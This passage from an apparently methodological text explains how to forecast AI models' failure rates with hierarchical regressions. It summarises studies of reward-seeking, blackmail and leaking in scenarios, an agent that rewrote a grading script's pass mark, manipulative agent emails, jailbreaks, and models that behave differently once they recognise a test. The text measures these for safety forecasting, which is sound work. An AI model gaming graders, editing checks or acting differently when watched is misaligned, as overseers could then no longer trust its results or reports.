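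Suppose an average developer's model fails 20 times per 100,000 replies at average capability, with *b*<sub>1</sub> = −0.2. A developer with *u* = −0.5 and *v* = 0.3 has a typical rate of 12 at average capability. Twenty index points higher, its typical rate rises to 15, while the average developer's falls to 13. A regression with only an intercept effect would predict that this developer's rate stays below the average developer's.

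Leaving out the developer altogether can reverse the sign of the capability slope. In another invented pool, one developer's models have capability index values of 130 and 140 and fail 10 and 20 times per 100,000 replies. A second developer's models have values of 150 and 160 and fail 5 and 10 times. Each developer's failure rate doubles with ten points of capability. But a single line fitted to all four log rates implies that the failure rate falls by 13% per ten points, because the second developer is more careful and its models are more capable.

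A regression that freely estimates a separate intercept for each developer recovers the doubling. The population version above may recover only part of it, because it assumes that developer effects are unrelated to capability, and in this pool they are related. An analyst can relax that assumption by adding each developer's average capability as a covariate.

The developer effect absorbs everything that a company's models share and the other covariates don't measure, including training data, safety work, and the kind of users they attract. It also absorbs differences in grading if each company grades its own models. The equation treats the effect as constant over time, so it fits poorly when a company overhauls its safety training between two releases.

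With only four developers, the answer will depend heavily on the priors on σ<sub>u</sub>, σ<sub>v</sub> and ρ, as it does on the prior on τ in a small pool. If most developers have only one or two models, dropping the slope effects or giving σ<sub>v</sub> a tight prior may be better.

For a developer not yet in the data, the equation assumes that *u* and *v* are drawn from the same distribution as for the existing developers, which treats the new developer as exchangeable with them. The forecast is centred on the average developer's line, with the spread between developers added to τ. That assumption would be wrong for a start-up that fine-tunes another company's open model, because the start-up's model will probably share some of that company's effect. If the analyst used ordinary indicator variables instead of treating developers as draws from a population, the equation would give no forecast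 for a new developer.

### Coding the training method

After the main run on text, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The regression can include the logarithm of the compute spent on RL, with a separate indicator for models that had none, since zero has no logarithm. Epoch assumes that RL uses between 0.05 and 0.20 of a chip's peak speed, a fourfold range, so estimates of RL compute will often be noisier than estimates of compute for the main run. The regression can also include the variety of RL tasks, measured by the logarithm of the number of training environments (kinds of task with their own graders).

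The type of safety training is a category. One type becomes the baseline and each of the others gets a 0-or-1 indicator, like the one for continuous pumps. In this invented pool the baseline is training on human ratings:

| Model | RL compute (log<sub>10</sub> FLOP) | Environments (log<sub>10</sub>) | Written principles | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
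| B1 | 22.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 24.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next model | 24.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is zero for all four models with a failure record, so its coefficient has no effect on their predictions and cannot be estimated from the data. Maximum likelihood gives no estimate, and in a Bayesian fit the coefficient keeps its prior distribution. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 90% range of 0.44 to 2.3 for the factor by which the new method multiplies the failure rate. Some software drops a column of zeros, and the forecast then rests on the unstated assumption that the new method works exactly as well as the baseline.

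Amount and variety are easier to carry over to a new model because they are quantities. The next model has a little more RL than B2, so the fitted slope gives a prediction for it, though the prediction may be wrong. An analyst can also use the spread among known safety methods to set the prior for a new one, but with only two or three known methods, the estimate of that spread is mostly a guess, as it was for reactor designs.

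The effects of method and developer are hard to separate when each company has its own training method. If only company B used written principles, and used them for every model, the regression could estimate only the sum of the company's effect and the method's effect. The pool above avoids this problem because both companies changed method between releases. But both also increased their RL when they did, so four models would still not be enough to separate the effects.

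### Why the method should matter

RL can change behaviour that the grader never scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how much. Let *s* be 1 if a reply shows some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if not. Let ω be the probability of that reply after an update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is, *T*, equals the covariance of the two:

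$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If 20% of replies flatter the user and an update makes each of them 10% more probable, the covariance is 0.02 and the share of flattering replies rises to 22%. The increase is the same whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that tends to come with it.

Soubki and colleagues used RL to train a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. All the runs used the same algorithm, reward rule and number of updates, so a covariate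 for the amount of RL would be equal for all of them and could not capture this effect of the training tasks' content.

At a much larger scale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one RL run, before any safety training. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it thinks the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty for one copy, and the reverse for the other.

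Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, on a task that required it. The fuller account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

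All the versions come from one run, so they share a developer and the original training data, unlike a pool of released models. Their capability still differs, since a model normally becomes more capable during RL, and safety training might shrink the difference in behavior before release. Even so, the result is a good reason to include the amount of RL as a covariate. It also makes the failure rate harder to interpret, because a reward-seeking model may behave well in a test that appears to grade honesty and worse when it expects a different grader or none.

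The variety of a model's RL training may affect its failure rate, as well as the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. This is plausible because a trick that suits one task gets no reward on the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. If the hypothesis is right, the coefficient for variety should be positive for failures that come from reward-seeking, though it could be negative for other kinds.

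In a smaller study, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in much more than the amount of RL. Still, the result casts doubt on using a single regression coefficient for log RL compute, which assumes that a tenfold increase has the same effect in both models. An analyst with enough models could let the coefficient vary by developer, as the capability slope does. With only a few models, a wide prior on the coefficient would better reflect the uncertainty.

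## What pooled AI results say about each covariate

Published studies test parts of this regression, usually one or two covariates at a time. Most report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the models agree exactly, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. It shows the direction of a relationship and how consistent it is, but not its slope, so an analyst can use these results to choose covariates and set priors but can't take coefficients from them.

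### Capability

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared capability with misbehaviour in 41 models from 12 developers. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The standard error for any one model is at most 5 percentage points, so most of the spread between models is not sampling error.

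The team began with 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was −0.44 in these models, so the more capable ones tended to misbehave more. The team then added 19 models in two batches. The correlation was +0.54 in the first six, +0.01 in the other 13 and +0.07 in all 19. Across all 40 models with usable results, it was −0.16.

There are too few models to tell whether newer models broke the pattern. The correlation rose by 0.27 from the original 21 models to all 40, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78. If we treat the models as independent, a gap as large as the one between the original and added models would arise by chance about one time in eight. The original correlation of −0.44 was itself very uncertain, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09. Wang and colleagues did rule out one explanation, a change in the mix of developers.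 When they drew subsets of the larger pool with the original mix, the typical correlation was −0.17, far from −0.44.

Capability correlated differently with other outcomes. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, was +0.08 in the original pool and +0.34 in the larger one. Its correlation with success on customer service tasks was +0.60. The coefficient for capability may therefore have opposite signs for blackmail and jailbreaks, and an analyst who tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did, should not expect one coefficient to fit them all.

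*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its rate of misconduct. The study examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. An AI classifier flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and the rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across 13 models. The study measured capability by the profit a model made when it ran a business alone, which was known for 12 of the models. The correlation between this profit and the misconduct rate was −0.07, and two other AI classifiers gave similar figures. With only 12 models, a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction would still be compatible with this result.

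### Model size

None of these studies uses training compute. The nearest substitute is parameter count, which developers publish for open models. Comparing two sizes within a model family also keeps the developer and much of the training method the same.

Failure rates rise with model size in some families and fall in others. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% with 4 billion, 15.6% with 12 billion and 14.5% with 27 billion. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the parameter count implies that the rate roughly doubles with ten times as many parameters. The larger models often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full.

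*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared model sizes in two more families. Its 40 scenarios give an agent a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the agent must recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible, and the agent can edit the laboratory results of the others. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to meet the target and another that only makes the target attractive. A panel of AI judges decides whether the agent intentionally broke a rule.

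| Comparison | Smaller model's violation rate | Larger model's violation rate | Safe with smaller, unsafe with larger | Unsafe with smaller, safe with larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion to 120 billion parameters | 28.8% | 36.2% | 12.5% (10 of 80) | 5.0% (4 of 80) |
| Qwen3.6, 27B to Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1.2% (1 of 80) | 16.2% (13 of 80) |

The evidence for Qwen is much stronger than the evidence for gpt-oss. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Qwen's 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as gpt-oss's 10 to 4 would occur 18% of the time. Both figures treat the two versions of a scenario as independent, so they overstate the evidence somewhat. However, the Qwen comparison isolates the effect of size less well, because Max-Preview is a proprietary model and may differ from the 27B model in other ways.

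The records of the agents' actions suggest why greater size could either raise or lower the failure rate. In one scenario, at least 85% of students had to pass an assessment. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the script, found the setting for the pass mark and changed it until everyone passed. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen model chose cheap tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain in order to meet a cost target. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered a scan despite the cost. A more capable model is better both at finding shortcuts and at recognising why it shouldn't take them, and the net effect seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

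The effect of size depends on the test as much as on the model family. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Among 46 open models, larger ones complied less often, with a correlation of −0.36 between size and violation rate. The smallest Gemma 3 model, which had the lowest unsafe rate of its family in *SSP-Bench*, violated medical ethics on more than 80% of the robot instructions. A regression on size fitted to one of these tests would predict failure rates on the other very poorly.

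Part of the apparent effect of size comes from competence at the task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) splits the share of safe plans into two factors, the share of plans that would work and a measure of safety awareness. Across 18 open models, the share of workable plans rose clearly with size, while safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% and rose about a sixth as steeply. If safety awareness is 50% for every model and the share of workable plans rises from 40% to 80%, the share of safe plans rises from 20% to 40% through better planning alone.

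On other tests, competence makes strong models look worse. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models, scored as the safest. A forecaster who cares about harm may want to count failed attempts as safe, but can expect the failure rate to rise as models get better at completing tasks.

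### Release date

Release date was the best single predictor in the robot study. Its correlation with the violation rate was −0.61 across all 72 models, proprietary and open, so later models tended to comply less often with harmful instructions. The correlation for size was −0.36, but it covers only open models. Among those models, the correlation for date was −0.46, much closer to the figure for size.

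Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a hierarchical regression with both covariates to 45 open models. A release date one standard deviation later lowered the violation rate by 13.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 17.6. A size one standard deviation larger, on a log scale, lowered it by 10.5 points, with an interval from 5.5 to 15.4. Date had a slightly larger effect, but the intervals overlap heavily and both covariates clearly belong in the regression. The residual standard deviation was 15 points, so the violation rates of two models of the same size and date could still differ widely.

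The date stands in for whatever developers improved over the period, probably including their safety training, so its coefficient should apply best to the failures that developers worked on. The robot study tests whether models refuse harmful instructions, which developers have long trained them to do, although some of its instructions look plausible on the surface.

The constraint benchmark involves no openly harmful request, and newer models were no better on average. Li, Fung and colleagues ran nine models and their predecessors from 2025 on the same scenarios:

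| Family | Older version | Newer version | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
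| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The average change is an increase of 1.3 points, with a standard error of 3.7. Only two changes have intervals that exclude zero, and both are increases. A single coefficient for date would be close to zero and would not describe either Grok or Gemini. Violations became less severe on average in three families (GLM, MiniMax and Gemini), but a regression on the failure rate alone would not show this.

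A regression on log rates would also weigh these changes differently. Grok's increase is the largest in percentage points, but its rate rose by a factor of only 1.6, while GPT's rose by a factor of 3.4. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but its true chance of a violation in a new scenario could be as high as 8.8%.

### Developer

Differences between developers were more consistent than differences between capability levels. The study by Wang and colleagues included four to eight models from each of six developers, too few for a reliable correlation within each developer. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was positive for Anthropic (+0.71) and OpenAI (+0.59) but negative for Meta (−0.40), Google (−0.60), Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). For resisting jailbreaks, it was +0.80 for Qwen, slightly lower for Anthropic and OpenAI, and −0.40 for Meta,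 Google and Mistral.

The averages, weighted by the number of models, are near zero (−0.14 for blackmail or leaking and +0.26 for jailbreaks), but the individual correlations range from strongly negative to strongly positive. Slopes that differ between developers would produce this spread. Chance would also produce much of it, since four randomly ordered models fall into perfect increasing or decreasing order one time in 12.

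The differences in level are easier to see. o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had about the same capability score, but they blackmailed or leaked in 1%, 30% and 81% of decisions, respectively. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety rankings for capability and compared the seven developers that had at least three models each. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail or leaking, and about 57% in resisting jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, these shares stayed within 27–39% and 41–69%. The adjustment covers only knowledge tests, so some of the difference could still come from other skills, such as planning.

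Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a similar contrast. Meta tested its own model and three others that it treats as peers on 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its beliefs. When the testers could establish the belief, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contradicted it 13% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 50% and Qwen3-Coder 52%. All three solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of a set of hacking challenges, so they were roughly comparable in at least that skill.

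The company may not be the cause of the fourfold difference. The test ran gpt-oss-120b at a high reasoning level, a setting the other two models don't have. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Meta's own model also reasons before it answers and contradicted its beliefs in 55% of cases. That rate fell by about 11 points, to 45%, when the grader could also read the reasoning, even though the model was the same.

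By contrast, Li, Acquisti and colleagues conclude from the vending machine study that the developer isn't the main source of variation. The average misconduct rate was 15.2% for five Anthropic models, 11.9% for four Google models and 11.2% for three OpenAI models. These averages have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while models from one developer differed by about 10 points.

The study has too few models to support that conclusion strongly. If all three developers had the same true average, chance differences among their models would typically produce a spread of about 5.5 points, more than the study found. But three averages give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, and a true spread between developers of up to about 8 points is also compatible with the data. These three developers may also resemble each other more than the 12 in the other study do. An analyst should not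 apply a spread estimated from three large companies to a start-up.

### Training method

Developers seldom publish enough about their methods for anyone to pool them, so the evidence comes mostly from pairs of related models. For example, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 47% and 50% on GPQA, but on AgentHarm they completed an average of 22% and 61% of each harmful task. A regression on size, capability and developer would predict nearly the same rate for both. The difference presumably comes from changes in training, though each model was tested on AgentHarm only once.

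*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) found another weakness in the same newer model. Although Llama 3.3 70B is newer and larger than Llama 3.1 8B, it followed the rule to refer patients to a doctor in 91.3% of cases, against 98.7% for the older model. It therefore failed nearly seven times as often on this measure, but it was no worse at avoiding inappropriate diagnoses.

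The robot study tested one method more systematically. Nakao and Takemoto paired 14 models that had further training on medical material with the general models they came from. The violation rate fell in seven pairs, and the average change was a decrease of 3.4 points, well within chance. A 0-or-1 indicator for medical training would get a coefficient near zero. But the effect varied by product. All the UltraMedical models had lower rates than their originals, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models had higher ones. MedGemma was worse than its original at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. "Medical training" is evidently too broad a category for a single indicator, and "reinforcement learning" and "written principles" may be too.

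### Why few models cannot separate the covariates

Small pools easily produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues first had results from seven models on two safety benchmarks, AgentHarm and R-Judge. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe, and the team measured how often it correctly judged the harmless ones safe. The two scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Similarly, the correlation between R-Judge and knowledge fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

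An analyst who tries several covariates on seven models will probably find one that appears to predict the failure rate. A pool of one developer's recent releases is often about this size.

More models help less if their covariates move together, as compute, training method and release date tend to. For a regression with two covariates, where every model's rate is known precisely, the variance of the first coefficient is

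$$\text{Var}(\hat b_1) = \frac{\tau^2}{(n-1)\,s_1^2} \times \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

*n* is the number of models, *s*<sub>1</sub> is the standard deviation of the first covariate and *r* is its correlation with the second. The last factor, the *variance inflation factor*, is 1 when the covariates are uncorrelated and 5.3 when *r* is 0.9 (1 / (1 − 0.81)).

For example, an analyst might fit a regression to 20 models, with capability and release date both measured in standard deviations. The residual spread is 0.5 and the estimated coefficient for capability is −0.2. If capability and release date were uncorrelated, the coefficient's standard error would be 0.11 and its 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.26 and the interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.3. The analyst would then need more than 100 models to bring the standard error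 back to 0.11, and a few more years of releases on the same trend would not reduce the correlation.

The sum of the two coefficients loses little precision. Its standard error is 0.12 in this example, while the standard error of their difference is 0.51. The regression can therefore predict the effect of raising both covariates by one standard deviation quite well, but it can't separate their individual effects. This is enough to predict the failure rate of a new model that continues the trend, but not of one that breaks it, such as a small model trained late with a new method. The analyst also can't use the coefficients to decide whether more compute or a different method would change the failure rate.

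A well-chosen pool can reduce the correlation between covariates. Developers of open models often release several sizes at once, so size and date were only weakly related in the robot study, and the standard errors for both are only slightly larger than they would be with unrelated covariates. But date and developer overlapped. The Llama models, which had an average violation rate of 81%, belong to series that Meta released in 2024, while the Qwen and Gemma models include releases up to 2026. After allowing for size and date, the regression estimated zero variance between families, but it may have attributed to date a difference that was due to the developer, Meta. Because the pool has only four families, Nakao and Takemoto call the zero estimate suggestive rather than conclusive.

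Models from one family also carry less information than the same number of unrelated models. If each developer has *m* models and any two of them have residuals with correlation ρ, then for a covariate that differs only between developers, *n* models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 40 models in the blackmail study come from about 12 developers, or 3.3 each. If we use the 34% share from that study as a rough value for ρ, the 40 models are worth about 22. For jailbreaks, with 57%, they are worth about 17. The loss is smaller for a covariate that varies within each developer, since comparing a developer's own models removes whatever they share.

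Ignoring this dependence makes results look too certain. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. A test that treats the 19 models as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.0005, but when the team resampled whole developers instead of single models, the 95% interval was +0.17 to +0.97. The correlation is probably real, partly because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but it could be much weaker than +0.72.

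Models from different companies can also be related. The 14 medical models in the robot study are modified versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the same pool. In the vending machine study, the dependence arises during the test because the agents write to each other. The odds that an agent sent a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same correspondent, so a model's measured rate depends partly on which competitors it met.

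### Models that recognise a test

All the rates above come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. Let λ be a model's failure rate when it doesn't recognise the test, *q* the share of test cases it recognises, and κ its failure rate in recognised cases as a fraction of λ. The measured rate is then

$$\lambda_{\text{measured}} = \lambda\,(1 - q + \kappa q)$$

If *q* and κ were the same for every model, all the measured rates would be too low by one factor. Only the intercept of the regression would be wrong. The slope goes wrong when stronger models recognise more tests, as in this invented example, where a model never fails in a test it has recognised (κ = 0):

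| Model | True failures per 100,000 | Share of tests recognised | Measured failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Middle | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Strongest | 20 | 90% | 2 |

Capability has no effect on the true rate here, but the regression would estimate that the strongest model fails one ninth as often as the weakest. The error would not show in the residuals, because the measured rates fall smoothly. The bias can also go the other way, with κ above 1, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction might play along and misbehave more than it would in a real situation. The scenarios in the blackmail study are openly artificial, and some of the differences between models in that study may reflect how each model interprets an artificial scenario.

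Models differ in how well they notice artificial material. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied prefilling, in which testers insert words into a conversation as if the model had written them. When asked whether they had written the inserted words, four of eight models did better than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the clearest case, and it never disowned words it had written in that experiment. In a separate test, it disowned 88% of planted records of misaligned actions. That test had no genuine records for comparison, so the model may have given some of those answers to deny bad behaviour rather than because it recognised that the records were planted.

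This is only one way to recognise a test, and the study doesn't measure how recognition varies with a capability index. Recognition probably rises with capability, since noticing that a file or a message looks wrong is itself a skill. Testers can't rely on models to say when they recognise a test. When the team only asked models to continue a conversation with replaced messages, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, although several could detect it when asked directly.

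An analyst could measure *q* by asking each model directly and add it to the regression as a covariate. However, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. If recognition rises closely with capability, their effects will also be hard to separate, as with capability and date. Failure rates from ordinary use avoid most of this bias, but they exist only for models that people already use.

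## Predicting beyond the most capable model in the data

Developers most want a forecast for the model they are about to release, which is usually more capable than any in the pool. The regression's straight line can be extended to any capability level, but the resulting forecast may be badly wrong. If the regression's two assumptions hold (exchangeable residuals and the right shape for *f*), a short formula gives the likely size of the error.

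### The variance of a forecast

Suppose the analyst has measured the failure rates of *J* AI models well enough to ignore noise in the counts. (Noise in a count of *n* failures adds about 1/*n* to the variance of a log rate.) Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the log failure rate of model *i* and *x*<sub>i</sub> its capability. The regression is easiest to analyse with capability measured from its average:

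$$y_i = a + b\,(x_i - \bar x) + \varepsilon_i, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum_{i=1}^{J} (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

The residuals are independent and have variance τ². Least squares estimates the height of the line and its slope as

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{J}\sum_i y_i, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)\, y_i}{S_{xx}}$$

The height is an average of *J* log rates, so its variance is τ²/*J*. In the slope, each residual has the weight (*x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄)/*S*<sub>xx</sub>. The squares of these weights add up to 1/*S*<sub>xx</sub>, so the variance of the slope is τ²/*S*<sub>xx</sub>. The two errors are uncorrelated because the deviations *x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄ sum to zero.

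A new model with capability *x*\* has its own residual ε\*, so the forecast misses its log rate by

$$\varepsilon^* - (\hat a - a) - (\hat b - b)(x^* - \bar x)$$

These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var} = \tau^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{J} + \frac{(x^* - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}\right)$$

The 1 comes from the new model's own residual, and more data on other models will not reduce it. The 1/*J* comes from error in the height of the line. The last term comes from error in the slope. It is small near the middle of the data and grows with the square of the distance from the middle. A pool of models that covers a wide range of capability has a large *S*<sub>xx</sub>, which makes the slope estimate more precise.

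In a hypothetical example, eight models have capability index values of 100, 110 and so on up to 170, and the estimated τ is 0.8. The index values average 135, and *S*<sub>xx</sub> is 4,200. The fitted line predicts 20 failures per 100,000 replies at 135, and the predicted rate falls by 0.02 on the log scale for each point, or 18% for every ten points. Because the analyst estimates τ from only eight models, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96.

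| Capability of the new model | Variance as a multiple of τ² | Central forecast per 100,000 | Multiply or divide by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1.13 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 to 159 |
| 190 | 1.85 | 6.7 | 14 | 0.5 to 95 |
| 220 | 2.85 | 3.7 | 27 | 0.1 to 99 |

The prediction interval is wide even in the middle of the data. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* distinguishes a confidence interval, which covers the position of the line, from a prediction interval, which also covers the scatter of individual cases around it. At 135 the analyst knows the line to within a factor of 2, but a single new model can be several times better or worse than typical. Reporting the confidence interval as the forecast would make the forecast look far too precise.

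### Curvature too slight to detect

The formula takes the straight line for granted. Suppose that the true log rate also contains a term *c*(*x* − x̄)², with *c* = 0.0005 per squared point, so that it bends slightly upwards. A line fitted to the eight models absorbs part of the bend. The part that it misses is

$$c\left[(x - 135)^2 - 525\right]$$

where 525 is the average of the eight squared deviations. Among the eight models this lies between −0.25 and +0.35, well below the residual spread of 0.8. An analyst who added a squared term to the regression would estimate *c* with a standard error of 0.0006, so the true value is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. The usual significance test would detect it about one time in ten.

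At 190 the missing part is 1.25, which makes the typical failure rate 3.5 times the forecast. At 220 the missing part is 3.35, which makes the typical rate about 28 times the forecast, or 104 failures per 100,000 instead of 3.7. The upper limit of the interval at 220 is 99 per 100,000, so about half of new models would exceed a limit that only 2.5% of them should exceed.

More data from the same range could make the analyst more confident without improving the forecast. With two models at each capability level instead of one, the interval at 220 narrows from a factor of 27 to a factor of 11, but the typical rate on the curve is still 28 times above the line. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) shows the same effect with an imaginary machine whose output, because of friction, rises slightly less than in proportion to effort. O'Hagan fits a straight line through the origin to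 simulated data with efforts up to 4. At an effort of 6, the true ratio of output to effort is 0.50. The fitted ratio is 0.562 with 11 observations, about two standard errors too high, and 0.571 with 91 observations, about six standard errors too high.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove a general version of this. Take any two curves, *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, that agree at a point *x*<sub>0</sub> in the data, and suppose their slopes never exceed *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub>. Moving away from *x*<sub>0</sub>, each curve can rise or fall by at most its maximum slope times the distance, so

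$$|g_1(x^*) - g_2(x^*)| \le (L_1 + L_2)\,|x^* - x_0|$$

If two curves for the hypothetical pool agree at 170 and neither is ever steeper than 0.04 per point, their forecasts can differ by a factor of up to 5 at 190 and 55 at 220. Two plausible curves may still agree far beyond 170, but the data can't show whether they do. King and Zeng therefore call it futile to search for a better statistical model that far from the data without better data, better theory or a different question.

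They measure distance as a share of the range that the data cover, averaged over the covariates. By that measure, 190 is 29% of the range beyond the most capable model in the pool, and 220 is 71% beyond it. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) describes a comparable problem, predicting damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster joints of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier shuttle flights had launched at temperatures between 53 and 81 °F, and the next launch was to be at 31 °F. That is 79% of the range below the coldest earlier launch, though the data came from 23 flights, compared with eight models in the pool.

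### New combinations of familiar values

With one covariate, the analyst can see at once whether a new model is outside the range. With several, each value may be familiar while the combination is new, which statisticians call hidden extrapolation. The standard check uses *leverage*. Let **X** be a table with one row per model, containing a 1 and the model's covariates, and let **x**\* be the same row for the new model. Its leverage is

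$$h^* = \mathbf{x}^{*\top} (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X})^{-1} \mathbf{x}^*$$

With a single covariate, the new model's leverage *h*\* equals 1/*J* + (*x*\* − x̄)²/*S*<sub>xx</sub>. The predictive variance is τ²(1 + *h*\*). The analyst computes the leverage of every model in the pool and treats the prediction as an extrapolation if the new model's leverage exceeds all of theirs.

Suppose the eight hypothetical models also differ in how much compute went into reinforcement learning (RL):

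| Capability | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute (log<sub>10</sub> FLOP) | 21 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Leverage | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A developer now gives a small model a great deal of RL, so that it has a capability of 110 and RL compute of 24. Both numbers are within range. But its leverage is 3.2, more than six times the largest in the pool, and with τ still at 0.8 its 95% interval extends a factor of 67 each way. A model with a capability of 190 and RL compute of 25 exceeds the range on both covariates, yet its leverage is only 0.85 and its interval a factor of 16. It continues the pattern in which capability and RL rise together, so the forecast depends mainly on their joint effect, which the pool shows fairly well. (Both intervals still assume that the log rate is linear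 in each covariate.)

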